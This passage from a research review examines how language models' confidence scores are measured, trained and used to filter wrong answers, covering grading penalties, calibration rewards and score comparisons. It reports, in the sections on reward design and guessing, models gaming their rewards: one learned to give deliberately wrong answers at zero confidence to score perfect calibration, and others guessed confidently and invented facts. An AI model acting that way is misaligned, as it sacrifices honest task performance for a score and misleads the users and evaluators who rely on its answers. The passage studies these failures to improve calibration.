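Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy but look like evidence, while running code gives definite feedback. But the two tools were tested on different kinds of question, which could also explain the difference. The experiment covers only one small model, whose average confidence in wrong answers stayed above 0.85 in every setting. The table also leaves out correct answers, so the lower numbers for mathematics could reflect less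 confidence in all answers rather than a better ability to recognise errors.

Scores for single steps also do not determine the score for a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each step has a calibrated score of 0.9. If the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of cases. If they always fail together, it succeeds in 90%. If no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, one of them fails every time and the task never succeeds. Each step's score is calibrated in all three cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors in real agents' steps are related, because each step builds on the agent's earlier output. Multiplying the scores therefore does not reliably give the probability that the whole task succeeds.

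The timing of a confidence score also matters, because a low score at the end of a task is of little use if the agent deleted the wrong file in its third step. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints during the task. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining the results from all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. Some uncertainty comes from outside the model, for example when a website returns outdated information, and neither the model's token probabilities nor its activations can fully reveal it.

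## Training a language model to report calibrated confidence

The methods in the previous section extract a score from a finished model. Developers can also change what the model learns, and the stages of training affect its confidence differently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting base model tends to have calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The later training that turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model often makes it overconfident, unless the developers reward calibration directly.

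### Why next-word training favours calibration

Pretraining scores a language model's prediction of each next token with a penalty called the log score. This scoring rule is strictly proper, which means the model's expected penalty is lowest only when it gives each token its true probability of coming next. If tokens given a probability of 0.9 are correct only 80% of the time, the average penalty would be lower at 0.8, so training pushes the probability down.

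*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalises this argument. Suppose we take all the texts to which a model gives more than some fixed probability, multiply their probabilities by a common factor, and rescale all probabilities to total 1. If the model gives these texts more or less total probability than their real share, some factor slightly above or below 1 lowers the average penalty. A model that can make such a simple adjustment should therefore end pretraining with little error of this kind. This covers only one threshold, and a small error there is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. The argument applies most directly to lettered options, where the next token is the whole answer.

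The image classifiers discussed earlier were also trained with the log score and became overconfident, but they were trained on the same examples many times. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, which probably explains part of the difference in calibration.

A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it has not learned. Calibration requires it to spread its probability over 365 dates, so the date it produces will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

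### What later training changes

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report compares the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. On four-option questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before this training but not after it. Kadavath and colleagues had found that training on human preferences similarly worsened another model's calibration, and that adjusting its temperature, a single number that controls how spread out its probabilities are, largely corrected the problem.

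This can happen because the reward favours always choosing the option most likely to be right. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. A model that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. A model that always chooses A earns 0.6. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, although A is right only 60% of the time. *SanSi* (2026), which makes the same point about a specialised decision model, subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. A right answer given a probability of 0.9 then earns 0.1, and a wrong one loses 0.9. On average, this reward pushes the probabilities in the direction that lowers the Brier score. In three training runs, the ECE was between 0.064 and 0.093, compared with 0.079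 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, at about the same accuracy.

Training on human preferences has a similar weakness, because how much people prefer an answer doesn't measure how often it is right. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with three methods meant to improve calibration. Direct preference optimisation alone had the worst calibration of the four, and an extra round of fine-tuning aimed at calibration gave the lowest ECE.

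The problem persists in newer models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model became more accurate, but its confidence was nearly the same for every answer. The experiment used one small model, so it does not show how much this training changes confidence in the largest current systems.

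### Tests that reward guessing

Right-or-wrong grading also affects whether a model answers. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models often stop declining questions after this kind of training and answer assertively instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

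Their explanation is that most tests give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time, and on average scores 76, so it ranks higher despite making 24 errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

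Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering has a positive expected score when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the threshold of 0.75.) With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, while the guessing model drops to 76 − 72 = 4. Terven and colleagues use the same rule with all points multiplied by 1 − t.

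Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues propose adding an explicit confidence threshold to mainstream benchmarks. They expect a few separate hallucination tests, which already exist, to have little influence while the leading benchmarks reward guessing.

### Objections to the penalty

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it does, which varies between users, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this but reply that stating the threshold at least makes the grading objective. A single model can also be the best at every threshold if the instructions state which one applies, whereas developers have to guess how cautious the model should be if the penalty is hidden.

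Search tools don't eliminate hallucinations, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards a guess. Hallucinations are not strictly inevitable, though some consider them so. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. But such a system would decline most questions, so the example gives little indication of how rarely a broadly useful model could err.

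The scheme also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date gets the same score as one invented throughout. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories.

In practice, the penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right, since an overconfident model answers when it should abstain. Repeated penalties could teach it to be more cautious, but Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and their survey of benchmarks. They do not train models under both kinds of grading to compare the results.

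Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a related reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told the trained model always to answer and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. They suggest that a single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below it. This result does not show that the model was bad at deciding when to abstain, the skill that Kalai and colleagues' penalty is meant to improve.

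### From many thresholds to a scoring rule

Using many thresholds solves this problem. Let the model answer, state a confidence q, and count as having answered at every threshold below q and abstained at every threshold above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding up the points over all thresholds, with positive weights, gives a reward that is highest on average when q is the true chance of being right. If the weight of threshold t is 2(1 − t), the totals are

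Right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²  
Wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both lines become

Reward = c − (c − q)²

The first term rewards a correct answer and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

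Only the last term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero when q equals p, the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 60%, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6, but only 0.20 by stating 1. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both terms. With the calibration term alone, the expected reward for honest confidence would be −p(1 − p), and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn the maximum of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its ECE and Brier score were a perfect 0.

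Doubling the calibration penalty while keeping the first term unchanged makes the expected reward 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. If the log score replaces the Brier score, this happens when p is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The table shows the model's accuracy.

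| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| With Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| With log penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another the doubled penalty barely reduced it. Damani and colleagues also tried the log score on questions of the first kind with a larger model, and its accuracy fell only from 62% to 60%. A model can earn more under a faulty reward by behaving this way, but it does not always learn to do so in training.

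### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They trained one model on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs to make the question much harder to answer. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

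The table compares RLCR with the untrained base model, with training on right-or-wrong rewards, and with a second language model trained to classify the first one's answers as right or wrong. "Unfamiliar" is the average over six other datasets for the factual models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
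|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: none (base) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Factual: right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Factual: right or wrong, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Factual: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none (base) | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
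| Mathematics: right or wrong, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Right-or-wrong training lowered the ECE on the factual questions from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model answered more of them correctly. This doesn't contradict the claim that such training damages calibration, since the model's confidence had become useless for finding its wrong answers. Its stated confidence was between 85% and 100% almost everywhere. The model got 37% of the questions wrong, so an ECE of 0.37 is what would be expected if it had given every answer 100% confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE got worse.

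RLCR lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the factual questions and hardly at all in mathematics. It reduced the ECE to 0.03 on the factual questions and 0.10 in mathematics. The separate classifier was about as well calibrated in mathematics and ranked the answers considerably better, though it lost much of this advantage on unfamiliar tasks. It also requires training and running a second large model.

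An average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and ECE varied widely between tasks. The factual RLCR model had an ECE of 0.06 on trivia questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, so it must have been mostly overconfident. On common-sense questions it was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, so it was mostly underconfident. RLCR had evidently not taught the model to judge how hard an unfamiliar kind of question was. The model that always claimed near-certainty had an ECE of only 0.09 on the common-sense questions, because nearly all its answers were right.

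Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and the written analysis adds less. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the factual questions rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Better calibration, better discrimination or both

In principle, the reward favours both. Suppose a model answers 90% of the first half of the questions correctly and 30% of the second half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If it always states a confidence of 1, it earns an average reward of 0.20 per question. Always stating 0.6 raises this to 0.36 and brings the ECE to 0, although identical scores cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Stating 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second earns 0.45. A model can therefore gain most of the possible improvement in reward by lowering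 its confidence on every question, without learning which answers are doubtful.

Damani and colleagues' main model went beyond that, with its AUROC on the factual questions rising from 0.54 to 0.69. The gain was smaller for two other starting models, Qwen3-8B (0.53 to 0.58) and OLMo-2-7B (0.55 to 0.58), although both improved more on unfamiliar tasks.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from using RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

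They trace this to the confidence values that models state before training. Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they gave high values to wrong answers too. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it pushes weakly towards a confidence value that the model rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states either 0.95 or 0.6. The push towards 0.6, the better value, is about 25 times as strong if the model already states it half the time as it is if the model states it 1% of the time.

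Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 answers that are right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target still equals the share of right answers, 0.6. The researchers use equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model also practises stating low and medium confidence. The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods over 16 benchmarks, with comparable accuracy. Other groups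 have yet to confirm this, and the models were again small.

Another approach is to train a different score. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model so that agreement among its sampled answers corresponds to their correctness. Averaged over four datasets, this lowered ECE and raised AUROC for every model tested, while RLCR lowered both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCR because it measures the untrained model's confidence by agreement among samples and the RLCR model's by the number it states. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a readout that training can adjust directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the stated number but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

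## How well confidence scores predict wrong outputs

In most tests on image classifiers and question-answering language models, confidence scores rank right outputs above wrong ones better than chance, often with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.85. The scores' numerical values are less reliable than their ranking, and the best scoring method depends on the task.

### Classifiers on altered data

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared ways of producing confidence scores in an influential early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising clicks, then tested them on increasingly altered data, such as photographs with added blur or noise. As the alterations grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration got worse with every method. Good calibration on unaltered data did not reliably predict good calibration on altered data. Temperature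 scaling, for example, worked well on unaltered test data but much less well on strongly altered data, because the temperature had been chosen using unaltered examples. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, performed best on the altered data.

A shift in the input data can make scores poorly calibrated without changing how they rank outputs by accuracy. Suppose blur lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% for outputs scored 0.9, and from 60% to 40% for outputs scored 0.6. Both scores are now 20 percentage points too high, but rejecting outputs below a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 still removes the less accurate group.

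More elaborate scores do not always rank errors better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared the top softmax probability with specialised scores for image classifiers under several kinds of distribution shift, and the softmax probability did best overall. Calibration results on ordinary photographs also may not carry over to medical images. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt's results did not.

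### Short answers from language models

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on four kinds of question. The table leaves out methods that combine several signals. "Agreement" is the average similarity among five sampled answers; the researchers did not report it for two of the datasets.

| Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | AUROC | Sequence probability: ECE | AUROC | Agreement: ECE | AUROC |
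|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (BoolQ) | 0.183 | 0.65 | 0.203 | 0.67 | – | – |
| About a supplied text (SQuAD) | 0.124 | 0.57 | 0.122 | 0.84 | 0.149 | 0.76 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.309 | 0.70 | 0.147 | 0.84 | 0.134 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.335 | 0.55 | 0.104 | 0.84 | – | – |

Sequence probability had the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead over stated confidence ranged from 0.03 on yes-or-no questions to 0.29 in mathematics. The order was different for calibration, where stated confidence had the lower ECE on yes-or-no questions and agreement had the lowest on trivia.

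Small differences in this table mean little. The SQuAD test for sequence probability contained only 34 wrong answers, so its AUROC could easily be off by 0.03 or 0.04. The methods also scored different sets of answers. On trivia, 50% of the answers with a stated confidence were right, compared with 61% of those scored by sequence probability. The ECE of sequence probability also depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

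Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on eleven models, including GPT-4o and models with up to 123 billion parameters. The next table gives averages over the models for six methods on school science questions (SciQ) and other factual questions (PopQA).

| Score | SciQ: ECE | AUROC | PopQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
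| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on activations after the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Classifier on activations after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Score from attention patterns | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The score with the best calibration had the worst discrimination on both datasets. It was derived from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the others, and it behaved much like a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. The classifier that read the activations after the answer had the best discrimination on both datasets, but it needs labelled training questions and access to the model's internals. A variant of token probability scored only 0.02 lower.

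On PopQA, sequence probability ranked outputs well, but its scores were off by 39 percentage points on average. A correction such as Platt scaling can reduce that error but can't improve the ranking. Platt scaling lowered the ECE on PopQA from 0.39 to 0.28 but raised it slightly on SciQ, from 0.08 to 0.10. The AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed the same on both.

### Whether the same methods lead on every task

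Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods of scoring confidence on five models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. For 16 of these methods, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Two measures of agreement among sampled answers (Deg and EigV) ranked highest overall. Sequence probability came next, ahead of methods in which the model judges its own answer.

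That ranking averages seven measures of discrimination, calibration and selective prediction, which hides large differences between tasks. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, Deg had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia, 0.46 in mathematics and 0.55 in programming. Perplexity, which orders answers the same way as length-normalised sequence probability, had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.39 and 0.64 on the same tasks. On trivia the two ranked answers about equally well, but Deg had an ECE of 0.50 and perplexity 0.74. Some of Deg's overall lead may therefore come from calibration, which an analyst could correct afterwards.

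In mathematics, 14 of the 16 methods had an AUROC below 0.5 for this model, so they tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. Stated confidence was one of the two exceptions, at 0.55, although it was among the weakest methods on trivia. These results are fragile because the AUROCs depend on only a few correct answers. Without reasoning, the model got nearly all the problems wrong, and the average error rate along the risk-coverage curve was about 98% for most methods.

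Users who see only a model's text also have difficulty choosing a method. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only this text, using four models and four dataset settings, and no method was best in every case. Methods that compare several candidate answers generally did well, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding that asking for four guesses improved calibration. On questions with fixed options, methods that used the list of options had an advantage.

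A method's settings also affect how well its scores predict errors. When Hobelsberger and colleagues varied the sampling temperature for stated confidence averaged over several answers, AUROC usually rose with temperature up to about 0.7, but the best value differed between datasets. An analyst therefore has good reason to compare a few methods on labelled examples of the actual task. Sequence probability is a sensible starting point where the provider reveals it, since it needs almost no extra computation and performs well in most of these tests.

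### Claims in long answers

Bouchard and colleagues measured how well scores pick out false claims in longer texts. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about science and geography. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best variant of each method.

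| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly ten other answers imply the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| The claim's position in a graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Agreement among answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best score for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The simplest method, in the first row, was within 0.01 of the best in every case. The graph method requires splitting all the sampled answers into claims as well, which improved results very little. Stated confidence did worse than these two methods but better than the question-based one. Whole sentences are harder to score because a sentence can contain several claims. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of the claims were right, but only 46% of the sentences were.

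Calibration was weaker than discrimination. Most claim scores had an expected calibration error above 0.1, and three of the graph measures were above 0.6. The scores can therefore help users decide which claims to check first, but they are not reliable as probabilities.

A method that works on one company's model may give almost no information on another's. For whole biographies, the correlation between length-normalised sequence probability and the share of true claims was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for both Gemini models.

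### Questions with several valid answers

Most tests use questions with one correct answer, but real questions often have several or are too vague to answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to separate these cases. They took questions with several correct answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each: one with a single correct answer, one that asked for any one of the correct answers, and one that left out a detail needed to answer it. After people checked the results, 539 sets of three questions remained.

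The researchers tested 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures discrimination, or how well a score ranks better answers above worse ones. To calculate it, they rejected the least confident answers first, up to 75% of all answers, and tracked the quality of the rest. The ratio divides the score's gain over random rejection by the gain from a perfect ranking, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answers to vague questions counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification.

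| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Agreement (Deg) | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 scores did worse in the last three columns than in the first. Stated confidence went from one of the best scores to the worst when questions had several valid answers, although it remained competitive for GPT-4.1. On questions with one answer, stated confidence had a ratio of 0.86 for GPT-4.1, roughly twice the ratio for two smaller models. The poor results for stated confidence in tests of small models may therefore not apply to more capable ones.

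The failures on the two kinds of question have opposite causes. Suppose someone asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that knows both might name each half the time. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5, the samples often disagree, and the semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives one right and one wrong answer equally often gets the same scores. If a question has N equally good answers, a model that knows them all and gives each equally often has an entropy of ln N, so its scores show less confidence as the number of correct answers it knows increases.

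Vague questions make confidence scores too high. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and often repeated it, which produced high token probabilities and high agreement between answers. Their answers to vague questions appeared less uncertain than their wrong answers to clear ones.

Tomov and colleagues' *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. According to Goloburda and colleagues, it showed that such methods can perform almost randomly under aleatoric uncertainty, which includes questions with several valid answers, and it gave a theoretical explanation. The scores may still be useful for clear factual questions, but an AUROC from a trivia test probably overstates how well the same score works on the questions people actually ask. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might detect vague questions more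 often.

### Reworded instructions and changed answers

A useful score should not depend on irrelevant wording. Xia and colleagues kept each question fixed and worded the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared scores only where the answer's meaning stayed the same. On the two datasets in the earlier table, the standard deviation of a method's scores across wordings was between 0.01 and 0.11. It was at most 0.02 for stated confidence and highest for the classifier that read activations after the answer. If that classifier's average score for an answer is 0.8, an ordinary change of wording can move the score to 0.7 or 0.9, enough to cross a threshold.

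These were mild changes. Changing the request for the confidence itself had much larger effects in Tian and colleagues' tests.

A more serious fault of many scores was that they hardly changed when the answer did. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and compared the scores of the most common answer with those of the rarest. On SciQ, the difference in stated confidence was only 0.03 larger when the two answers had different meanings than when they had the same meaning. On PopQA, it was 0.07 larger. For P(True), the figures were 0.18 and 0.25. For the classifier that read only the question, they were zero, because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

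On PopQA, the classifier that never saw the answer still reached an AUROC of 0.82, much like the score based only on difficulty in Xia and colleagues' simulation. Such a score can help decide which questions to pass to a person. The comparison between answers also has a weakness, because it counts any change in the score, whether or not the change favours the correct answer. A large difference therefore does not prove that the score is good.

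### Stated confidence and commitment to an answer

A model's stated confidence may reflect how willing it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two steps. A model first answered a multiple-choice question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give that answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention the later decision.

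Four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, answered two sets of questions. Their stated numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a scale of ten verbal labels and 0.62 to 0.80 for temperature-scaled probabilities of the answer options. In one case, more than 98% of the stated numbers were 100, so they could hardly rank the answers.

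Kumaran then measured how well the same scores predicted whether the model would later keep its answer. The AUROC for this decision was typically 0.20 higher than the AUROC for correctness when the model stated its confidence as a number, and 0.13 higher when it used a verbal label. With token probabilities, the typical difference was 0.02. High stated confidence was therefore a much better sign that the model would keep its answer than that the answer was right.

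This difference could arise simply because a model withholds every answer whose stated confidence is low. Stated confidence would then predict the model's decision very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma 4, shifting the internal activations along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

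Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on harder tests, some with free-text answers. The results support using token probabilities instead of stated confidence to find errors when both are available. Stated confidence still gave some information about correctness, since its AUROC was above 0.5 in every case. These models had no special training in stating confidence. Damani and colleagues found that such training improved how well stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

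### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Agreement among samples cannot reveal an error that the model repeats. Hobelsberger and colleagues' trivia test gives some idea of how often this happens. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.79 in that test, so a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five.

In a more direct measurement, Bouchard and colleagues scored each claim in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies by how strongly the model's other answers supported it. They used an automated check against Wikipedia to judge whether each claim was true. Keeping only the better-scoring half of the claims raised the share judged true from 72% to about 90%, which still left about one in ten judged false. Out of 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

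Bouchard and colleagues found that scores comparing each claim or sentence with other sampled answers improved negligibly beyond five samples. Catching an error that the model repeats across samples requires a source outside the model, such as a document or a different system.

### Probability estimates from the models of 2026

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or several generations old. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a different kind of task, in which the system reads a short memo about an invented situation and estimates the probability of an outcome. In one case, the memo describes a healthcare company and the outcome is that it defaults on its debts within a year. Other outcomes include a scientific paper being accepted and an AI agent leaking confidential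 information.

Because the researchers wrote the rules that generate the cases, they know the exact probability for each memo. They can therefore check every estimate individually, whereas ECE has to compare groups of outputs with observed frequencies. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true probability is p and the system reports q,

KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

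The penalty is zero when the reported probability q equals the true probability p, and its average is the part of the log score that better estimates could have avoided. For example, one paper in the benchmark has an 86% chance of acceptance. Reporting 95% gives a penalty of 0.059, while reporting 77% gives 0.026. Both reports are off by nine percentage points, but near certainty the penalty is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

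GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. Eight of the 16 systems were "decision models", built to output probabilities instead of text, and they offered most of the best combinations of price and accuracy. In the main comparison, each system received 25 example memos with their outcomes. Giving the decision model Jev more examples improved its estimates on peer review and credit risk but made little difference on leaks.

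These results are weak evidence about confidence in factual answers, because estimating the default rate of companies like the one in the memo is a different task from judging whether a remembered date is correct. A low divergence on the memos does not show how often Sonnet 5.5 is right when it states 90% confidence in a trivia answer.

### What a threshold removes and what it costs

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested CoCoA, a confidence score that combines sequence probability with agreement among ten samples, on 500 trivia questions. The model answered 304 questions correctly and 196 incorrectly. Accepting only answers that scored above 0.8 kept 230 of the right answers and 34 of the wrong ones.

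The filter caught 162 of the 196 errors, or 83%, and the accuracy of the accepted answers rose from 61% to 87%. It also withheld 74 correct answers, about a quarter of all the correct ones. Accepting the same number of answers (264) at random would have let through about 103 errors, while a perfect ranking would have let through none. The same threshold had different effects on the other datasets.

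| Questions | Errors before | Errors accepted | Right answers before | Right answers withheld | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 196 | 34 | 304 | 74 | 61% | 87% |
| School mathematics | 160 | 21 | 340 | 167 | 68% | 89% |
| Yes or no | 105 | 15 | 395 | 246 | 79% | 91% |
| About a supplied text | 34 | 9 | 276 | 61 | 89% | 96% |

Accuracy after filtering looks similar for trivia, mathematics and yes-or-no questions, but the threshold withheld 24% of the right answers on trivia, 49% in mathematics and 62% on yes-or-no questions. A report that gave only the accuracy of the accepted answers would not show this difference.

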